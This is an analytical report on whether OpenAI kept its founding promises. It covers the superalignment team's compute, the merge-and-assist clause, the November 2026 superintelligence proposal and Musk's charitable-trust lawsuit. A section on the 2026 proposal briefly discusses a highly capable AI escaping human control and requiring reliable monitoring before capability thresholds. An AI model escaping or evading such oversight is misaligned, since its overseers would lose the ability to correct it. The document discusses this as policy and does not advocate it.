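Four people who worked on or closely with the superalignment team told Farrow and Marantz that it received only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

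OpenAI very probably broke this pledge, although the pledge and the estimates do not measure quite the same thing. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, while the four witnesses spoke of a share of the company's total, which was growing. But that total would have had to grow tenfold for 2% of it to equal the promised amount, and twentyfold for 1%. OpenAI also closed the team within a year, after giving it four years to solve the problem. The witnesses are anonymous, but Leike's complaint supports them, and OpenAI's denial, as Farrow and Marantz print it, includes no figure.

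The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website from October 2026, lists four safety teams as closed in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The first two closures are well documented. Farrow and Marantz confirm that OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in 2024, and Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, publicly announced in October of that year that OpenAI was disbanding the team. The *Report Card* cites only a careers website for the other two, which is a much weaker source.

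A company can close a team and continue its work by moving the researchers elsewhere, but OpenAI's comments to The New Yorker gave little reassurance that it had done so. When Farrow and Marantz asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. Altman told them that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's reply is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers do, but Altman's answer is better evidence of how much the subject matters to him, and he sets the budget. It also fits an earlier email to board members in which Leike ranked the company's priorities as product and revenue first, AI capabilities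 second, and alignment and safety third.

### Not to race

The Charter's most unusual promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Staff called this the merge-and-assist clause. If Google were about to build a safe AGI, for example, OpenAI might have to wind itself down and hand over its resources. Amodei has said he began drafting the Charter in early 2018 and spent weeks arguing for the clause with Altman and Brockman.

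OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. The Charter suggests one typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the rest to case-by-case agreements.

The first test came in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Amodei, who led the safety team and had helped pitch the deal, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the merge-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to protect it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei confronted him with it. Amodei read the text aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly.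 Altman says he does not remember this.

This account depends heavily on Amodei, who has an obvious interest as a competitor, and Farrow and Marantz describe the provision without quoting it. A veto over mergers also would not have cancelled the whole clause. Despite the clause's nickname, the Charter does not mention merging, and OpenAI could have stopped competing or lent its researchers to a rival without Microsoft's approval. But the veto would have given an investor a say over the fullest form of assistance, which is what Amodei had asked Altman to rule out. His "eighty per cent" is best read as an expression of his anger.

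In 2023, OpenAI was still presenting the clause as a safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause alongside the cap on investors' returns as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The recapitalisation removed the cap. According to Not For Private Gain, the clause survived because the MoU requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. But a duty to publish principles is weaker than the old operating agreement, a contract that put them above profit. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents told Farrow and Marantz that the company had diluted the Charter until it meant almost nothing.

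In April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He left out the Charter's promise to stop and assist, and wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter is still on the website and the MoU keeps it there, so Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But in its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he did not explain why he left out the commitment to stop and assist.

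There is no sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. Farrow and Marantz suggest that the time to do so had arguably come by June 2025, when Altman, writing about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), said that "the takeoff has started". Strictly, though, the clause applies only if a suitable rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. One of Not For Private Gain's questions to the attorneys general bears directly on this condition: does OpenAI think that no other frontier lab shares its mission? If another lab does share it, OpenAI should be watching whether that lab gets close to AGI first. Otherwise, OpenAI should be able to explain why none does.

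### The commitments of November 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea of slowing down in the second half of 2026, after a series of safety incidents. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that this included a two-week pause in a form of training for models OpenAI meant to release, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold. In September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported that he wrote on X a few days later that slower did not mean stopped, and that competition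 among American companies could not justify recklessness.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned these ideas into a proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would have to show that people can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

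They would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing evenly among ten options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure as a first step. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between labs and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

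Altman and Brockman cited as an example of restraint OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI said at the time that an incident had exposed a gap in its controls, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes put itself at a disadvantage when its own safeguards fail, but not that it would give way to a more careful competitor, which the Charter requires.

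Under the Charter, OpenAI promised to give up the race if a good rival was winning it, whatever other companies did. Altman and Brockman now want common standards so that cautious developers lose no ground, and they write that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally". They go further than the Charter in one respect, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. The Charter made no such commitment because it assumed that somebody would build AGI. But Altman and Brockman give no test for what counts as surrender and name nobody to apply one, and their commitment appears in a blog post, which lacks even the contractual force that the Charter once had.

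OpenAI had already called for limits in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested an agreed annual limit on the growth of AI capabilities and an international authority, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could inspect systems and require audits. The 2026 proposal has a more concrete measure but no inspector, and Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits. Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position for me", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

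### Does the record amount to betrayal?

A critic who claims that OpenAI betrayed its founding promises has to show that it made a promise, that the promise was binding, that OpenAI broke it, and that circumstances did not excuse the breach.

OpenAI made promises that differed greatly in precision and in the kind of obligation they created. The certificate bound the nonprofit in law, and the Charter bound the capped-profit company by contract. The founding post and the superalignment pledge probably created no legal duty, but people acted on such assurances. Donors gave money, and programmers took large pay cuts after Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit. A promise that others have relied on at their own expense has moral weight even if no court would enforce it.

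The evidence of a breach is strongest for the superalignment pledge. OpenAI also abandoned most of its early openness, though it had hedged that promise from the start and gave notice of the change in 2018. If Amodei describes Microsoft's veto correctly, it compromised the promise not to race, but nobody knows whether OpenAI would honour that promise in the situation it was written for. It is too early to tell whether AGI will benefit humanity, so critics who say that OpenAI has broken its central promise are predicting that OpenAI will break it.

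OpenAI's main excuse is that it needed money. Altman has said that by 2019 the founders realised they needed more than a nonprofit could raise, and that they had tried and failed to raise it. OpenAI also claimed in its Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. If the mission requires cutting-edge AI, and building it costs billions, then attracting investors serves the mission.

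Not For Private Gain rejects the first of those conditions. Its members argue that building AGI was never the mission, and they quote Brockman saying in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On this view, OpenAI needs billions only if humanity is better off with OpenAI at the frontier than with its competitors there, and the coalition thinks OpenAI's recent safety record makes that hard to believe. OpenAI has also warned that China could overtake the United States. The coalition answers that OpenAI could address that danger by helping another American lab, as the Charter envisages.

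The timing of the promises also weakens the excuse that OpenAI needed capital. In 2015 the founders expected to spend little at first, so they could fairly say that the cost of computing power surprised them. By the time they promised not to race, in the 2018 Charter, they knew about the cost, had privately doubted that a nonprofit could meet it, and wrote that they would need "to marshal substantial resources". In 2023 OpenAI already had Microsoft's billions and knew how much computing power it had secured when it promised a fifth of it to safety. A shortage of chips for paying customers might explain why the superalignment team did not get the promised computing power, but the pledge was meant to reserve it for safety despite such demands. The need for capital is a good reason for having created a company with investors and a partial reason for secrecy, since investors pay for methods that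 competitors lack, but it is a poor reason for the treatment of the superalignment team.

OpenAI's other defence is that wide access to AI is itself the benefit it promised. Altman wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" and warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* similarly claims that a future with widely distributed power is safer. This defence has a real basis in the founding post, which expressed the hope that AI would be broadly and evenly distributed, and ChatGPT has spread AI further than published papers could have.

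But using a system is different from controlling it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman contrasts control by a few companies with access for everyone, not with a range of competing providers. OpenAI could give everyone access and still decide what the models do, what they cost and when to withdraw them. Providing access may deliver some of the benefits of AI, but it does not release OpenAI from its promises about safety and racing, which it made as limits on how it would pursue those benefits.

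## Charitable trust: the founders' papers and Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betrayal. To win, he had to show that his gifts created a charitable trust, that OpenAI's leaders diverted them, that the law allowed him to sue, and that he sued in time. The jury decided only whether he sued in time, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its donors. But the lawsuit made public the founders' emails, call notes and diary entries, which are the best evidence of what they agreed.

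### What a charitable trust is

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it only for that purpose. If a donor gives a university $1 million for cancer research and the university spends it on a stadium, the university has breached the trust. A claim for breach requires a gift for a stated purpose, a duty to respect that purpose, use of the gift for something else, and a plaintiff with the legal right to sue.

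A charitable trust must have a reasonably specific purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in the federal court in Oakland, California, set out the law in a ruling of 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow. Under it, a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not.

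Musk also brought claims of other kinds, which require different proof.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | The recipient diverted a gift made for a specific charitable purpose | The jury found that Musk sued too late |
| Breach of contract | The other side broke an agreement | The judge dismissed the claim of an express contract, and Musk dropped the claim of an implied one in October 2025 |
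| Fraud | The defendant knowingly said something false to win the plaintiff's reliance, and the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and lost by it | It survived the January 2026 ruling but was not on the jury's verdict form |
| Constructive fraud | Someone who owed the plaintiff a special duty breached it by an act or concealment, and the plaintiff relied on them and lost by it | It survived the January 2026 ruling but was not on the jury's verdict form |
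| Unjust enrichment | The defendant received a benefit at the plaintiff's expense and it would be unjust to keep it | The jury found that Musk sued too late |

Fraud depends on what the speaker believed at the time. If Altman meant to keep OpenAI a nonprofit in 2017 and changed his mind in 2018, he did not commit fraud. He could still have breached a charitable trust, because a breach depends on how the recipient used the gift and does not require a lie.

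### The emails of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned startup-like pay.

Altman followed up in June with a five-part plan, which The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk agreed to all of it. In November, he emailed the others, urging them to announce $1 billion.

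Musk presented these exchanges and the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation as the terms of his gifts. He testified that he gave on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) answered that he was describing the organisation's general aims, which govern every gift and give no single donor a trust to enforce. OpenAI had reported no restricted donations in its tax filings or audited accounts, and Musk, who had access to them, never objected.

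Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's legal argument. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though such research is already part of the hospital's work. Similarly, a donor could give to a nonprofit, open-source organisation on the condition that it remain nonprofit and open-source. Whether Musk had done so was a question for the trial.

The founders' papers offer little support for Musk's case on openness. The founders had qualified the promise of open source in the certificate of incorporation. Musk also answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it need not share the science.

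His condition about nonprofit status has more support but is ambiguous. A promise to remain a nonprofit could mean that the charity would survive, or that the charity itself would do the work. The 2015 emails don't show which was intended, because the founders were not yet planning a commercial arm. The nonprofit still exists and controls the business, but Musk complained that in 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new capped-profit company.

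They also did not draw up a gift agreement. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer Marc Toberoff replied that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). Musk gave roughly $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million towards office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. He also gave four Tesla cars, which went to employees as bonuses.

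### The 2017 dispute over control

In June 2017 Musk told the others to find the cheapest way to ensure that computing power was "not a constraint", according to emails that OpenAI published in December 2024. Sutskever wrote in July that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware.

Musk, Brockman and Sutskever held a call in September, during that autumn's talks on a for-profit company. According to notes from the call, Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. Musk added that he would not shut down the nonprofit, which should "still exist in some form".

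In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted the words about a philanthropic endeavour to show that he had insisted on keeping OpenAI charitable, but they left out the reference to a B-corp. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) prints the longer passage and argues that Musk had agreed to combine a nonprofit with a company, the structure he was now suing over. The longer passage clearly supports OpenAI on this point. Musk can fairly say that he wanted a company with a public purpose, but not that he wanted OpenAI to stay purely a nonprofit.

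OpenAI has since added to its account of Musk's demand for control. It says he told the others that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. The call notes OpenAI published don't include these remarks, so the claims depend on the memory of people he was suing.

Sutskever's email to Musk and Altman of 20 September 2017, titled "Honest Thoughts", is better evidence about control. He wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk had said he did not want that, but Sutskever thought his conduct in the negotiations showed otherwise. Sutskever argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", so it should not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of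 chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

OpenAI cites the email to show that the talks failed because Musk demanded control, not because anyone wanted to protect a charity. Sutskever wrote it and sent it to Musk years before any lawsuit, which makes it hard to dismiss as a later invention. Musk's side could point to the questions for Altman, which show that a co-founder already distrusted Altman's motives in 2017.

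Musk replied the same day with an ultimatum: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay", and that otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between with OpenAI.

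Musk's fraud claim relied on these replies. He argued that Altman and Brockman reassured him while secretly planning a for-profit company, and that he kept paying because he believed them. OpenAI answered that their enthusiasm was not a promise, and that he had stopped his quarterly gifts in August, a month before the assurances. His later payments were for rent and made up less than a third of the total he gave, so even a successful fraud claim would have covered only that share.

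The ultimatum is also weaker evidence for Musk's idea of a binding condition than it first seems. He demanded that his co-founders commit to staying, and he left them free to build a startup elsewhere. But the email shows that he objected to his donations paying for the early work on a company that others would own, which is close to what he later accused them of.

According to OpenAI, Zilis explained in October that by commitment Musk meant two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted these terms. OpenAI says that in January 2018 Musk backed a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency, but withdrew his support by the end of the month. The plan would also have involved a for-profit subsidiary.

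### Brockman's diary

During the lawsuit, OpenAI had to hand over private notes that Brockman kept on his computer. Musk's lawyers call them a diary. Shortly before the trial, TechCentral's *Greg Brockman's diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026) suggested that a few pages of them might decide the case.

In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was the founders' only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, he recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit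 from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions".

Musk's lawyers treated the entries as close to a confession, because they showed that Brockman wanted a for-profit company, knew that information was being kept from Musk, and was thinking about his own wealth. At trial Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why Brockman, whose shares were now worth almost $30 billion, had not given $29 billion of that to the charity. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports his reply that the nonprofit held more than $150 billion of OpenAI shares because of the work he and others had done since Musk left. Molo also raised a $100,000 donation that Brockman had said he would make to OpenAI but never did.

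OpenAI interprets the same entries as showing that Brockman was trying to avoid a lie. By its account, he and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, and they refused because it would have been deceptive to accept and then change their minds. OpenAI published more of the 6 November entry, including a ranked list of options: a B-corp with suitable controls, then a well-funded nonprofit, then leaving to start something of their own. OpenAI says the two men told Musk and his staff about their preference.

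The longer text weakens the most damaging quotation. Brockman's sentence about a lie gives a reason not to make a promise, and he wrote it before deciding what to say. The capped-profit company came sixteen months later, not three. The remark that Musk's story would "correctly" be one of dishonesty is harder to explain away, because it implies that the founders were holding something back. As late as January 2018, Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit". In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, and left a jury to decide how to read them.

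The passage about stealing the nonprofit matters more to the charitable trust claim than the one about lying, because it shows that in 2017 Brockman saw a moral limit on what the founders could do with the organisation. But he thought of Musk as the victim, and Musk did not own the nonprofit, since a charity has no owners.

### From the complaint to the verdict

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, then withdrew the case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court in August. He and his company xAI eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. The judge dismissed many of them early, including racketeering, and deferred the competition claims to a second phase.

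In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but held that the existence of a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She still offered an early trial because she thought the public interest at stake was serious.

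OpenAI then asked her to decide the remaining claims without a trial. A judge may do that only if the undisputed facts entitle one side to win, and must read the evidence in the other side's favour. At the hearing in January 2026 she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). A week later she let the case proceed, ruling only that a reasonable jury could believe Musk.

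American judges normally decide claims about trusts and unjust enrichment without a jury. In April the parties agreed to use an advisory jury, whose verdict would guide the judge without binding her, and to leave remedies to a separate stage (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also sought $150 billion and the reversal of the 2025 recapitalisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

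The trial opened in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. Altman, Musk and other leading figures in the industry testified, partly about Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Lawyers gave closing arguments on 14 May. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She adopted the verdict in a written order two days later.

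### Why the claims came too late

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, so that people do not have to defend themselves after memories have faded and papers have disappeared. In Musk's case, the deadline was three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment.

Under California's discovery rule, the time limit for suing starts to run when the plaintiff discovers the facts or has reason to discover them, which may be later than the day of the wrong. The plaintiff need not be certain, but if a reasonable person would have become suspicious and investigated, the time runs from then, even if the plaintiff did nothing.

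Musk's charitable trust claim was too late if he had reason to know of it before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued in federal court. The cutoff for his unjust enrichment claim was 5 August 2022. For his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties, the cutoff was 14 November 2021, because he added Microsoft to the case only in November 2024. The American Bazaar gives all three dates.

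OpenAI had a long list of occasions on which Musk could have become suspicious.

| Date | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | He began to suspect, by his own later testimony, that his co-founders were tricking him |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company, and he did not reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement, and he did not reply |
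| 11 March 2019 | He asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm |
| July 2019 | OpenAI and Microsoft announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | He made his last payment, and wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |

The charitable trust claim was too late even if the three-year limitations period began on the last of these dates, in September 2020. The period would then have ended in September 2023, five months before Musk's state lawsuit and eleven months before his federal one. If it began with Microsoft's investment in July 2019, the federal lawsuit was more than two years late.

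Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it was going. In telling Musk about the capped-profit company, Altman wrote that its investors knew "they should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its intellectual property. OpenAI's representative testified that the company had to exceed a cap "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. Musk said he understood the truth only when Microsoft's $10 billion deal became public in 2023. FindLaw's explanation of the verdict says he realised it in 2022, when he learned that OpenAI was valued at $20 billion. He could have met the deadlines on either version if the jury had believed that he had no earlier reason to be suspicious.

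A donor may accept a small commercial subsidiary without accepting that it will absorb the charity's work, and Molo told the jurors that "the 2023 deal was different". In January, Gonzalez Rogers had thought Musk's point arguable enough for a trial. But under the discovery rule, the relevant date is when Musk should have started to investigate, not when he knew everything. He had publicly accused OpenAI of becoming Microsoft's captive, and he had the money and contacts to find out more. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody knows which event persuaded them.

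Musk's claim against Microsoft failed because his claim against OpenAI failed. To be liable for aiding and abetting, Microsoft had to know that OpenAI's leaders were breaching a duty and had to give them substantial help. Musk had some evidence that Microsoft knew, though the jury never considered that question. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he couldn't imagine that OpenAI's big donors had paid for an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". But as Local News Matters explains, Musk could not hold Microsoft liable for helping with a breach when he had brought his claim over the breach itself too late.

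### What the court left undecided

Jurors had to decide first whether Musk's charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims were too late, and to skip the remaining questions on any claim that was. Because they found both claims too late, they did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the principle that a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter may lose the right to a remedy. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees to build a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

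Both sides have since overstated the result. Musk wrote on X that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. The jury did not find this, and the lateness of Musk's claim does not show that it was true. OpenAI says on its website that jurors reached the verdict after "carefully weighing all the evidence" over several weeks. The jurors heard all the evidence, but they did not need to weigh most of it to decide that the claim was late.

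Molo told the Daily Journal that he thought the evidence of a breach was "quite strong". He had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. The comparison fits the 2019 transfer of staff and technology, but it leaves out that the charity kept control of the for-profit company and a large stake in it. The jury heard argument on whether that was fair value for what the charity gave up, but made no finding.

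### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said immediately that he would appeal, and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He could not appeal yet because a party normally has to wait until the whole case is over, and the competition claims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to make the first phase final on its own, which a federal rule permits if there is no good reason for delay.

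When Mondaq published *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a detailed Chinese-language account, in early autumn 2026, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. OpenAI's website said in November that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. This appears to refer to the trial judge's order of 20 May, not a higher court's decision. Readers could easily confuse the two because xAI has an appeal under way in a different lawsuit, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported in July that the lower court had dismissed that case twice.

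If Musk does appeal, he will find it hard to win. Appeals courts review a judge's reading of the law afresh, but they rarely overturn findings of fact, and when a person had reason to be suspicious is a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers hinted at this difficulty after the verdict, according to Fortune (2026). Musk would have a better chance if he found a legal error, such as one in how she explained the discovery rule to the jury. Even if he succeeded, he would probably get a new trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had breached a trust.

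In the second phase, Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition. They object to limits on whether OpenAI's investors can back its rivals and to the exclusive arrangements with Microsoft for technology and computing power. In June the judge expressed doubt about these claims, citing the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. If the talks fail, Proctor is to help her manage the rest of the case.

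OpenAI's counterclaims are also still open. The company accuses Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business prospects, as part of what it calls a campaign of harassment to help xAI. Musk and xAI denied the allegations in an answer filed on 10 August. The mediation covers these claims too, so a settlement could end the whole dispute without a court deciding what OpenAI owed its donors.

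### Who should police a charity

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue. He had given most of his money through donor-advised funds, accounts at a financial firm from which a donor recommends grants to charities. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money. Musk's early gifts went through Y Combinator's charity, which passed them on while OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption. OpenAI argued that these intermediaries were the real donors, and that in California even a direct donor could enforce a trust only if they had kept a right to get the property back.

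Gonzalez Rogers disagreed on both points. California's supreme court had held in 1964 that people other than the state attorney general could enforce charitable trusts, partly because one office cannot watch every charity. A later court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for not properly filling a professorship the donor had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers also worried that shutting out everyone who gives through an intermediary would leave many charitable gifts unprotected.

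OpenAI has a better argument about Musk in particular. He runs a rival company, and the remedies he sought would have removed OpenAI's leaders and undone the structure through which it raises money. He sued only after founding xAI, not in 2019 or 2020, when a judge could have reversed the changes far more easily. California's attorney general had also refused his request to sue in the state's name. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

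Musk's motives are a good reason to doubt his testimony and to be careful about remedies, but they are not evidence of what happened to the charity's assets. The emails and Brockman's notes would be the same evidence if a disinterested plaintiff had sued. An ordinary donor could hardly have afforded a case on this scale. A court can consider a self-interested plaintiff's complaint while refusing him personal benefits and directing any recovery to the charity.

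The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the verdict shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. The deadline for suing is a large part of that difficulty, because when a charity changes gradually, a donor may not have enough evidence of a diversion until it is too late to sue. Musk overstated the verdict's effect when he warned that it would set a precedent for looting charities and discourage giving, since a jury's finding about what he knew does not bind other courts. The January ruling, which let him sue as a donor, is more useful to future plaintiffs if they act sooner than he did.

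## Nonprofit control: from capped profit to public benefit corporation

Musk's lawsuit did not change OpenAI's structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware changed much more, because OpenAI needed them not to object to its plans. OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit still controls the business under the terms negotiated with them. Critics call that control hollow. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "control" means.

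### Three meanings of control

Control can mean the power to appoint a company's directors, a share of its profits, or the practical ability to stop it from doing something. A charity can have any of these without the others. It might appoint every director of a company that never pays it anything, or own a quarter of the shares and have no say in how managers run the business. Directors may also be unable to use their legal powers effectively. The nonprofit's board had full authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

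The table shows the nonprofit's position under each version of the structure. Most entries come from the Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the final deal with what came before.

| Structure | Appointing directors | Share of profits | Ability to say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit's board governed the business directly | About 2% of the equity, according to reports from 2023, plus all returns above investors' caps | The board could overrule managers on any matter |
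| Plan of December 2024 | Only a minority shareholder's vote | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion, and nothing from above the caps | None |
| Plan of May 2025 | The nonprofit would keep control | Shares of unstated value, which OpenAI put at over $100 billion in September | Undefined |
| Structure since October 2025 | The Foundation alone appoints directors, but other shareholders can also remove them | 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold | Approval over safety and security decisions and some major corporate changes |

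### What the nonprofit had from 2019

Under the capped-profit structure, managers answered to the nonprofit's directors, who had to put the mission ahead of profit. The directors could in principle have cancelled a product, refused an investment or closed the business. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from the licence it gave Microsoft, its largest investor, so the directors could have refused to sell Microsoft any AGI that OpenAI built.

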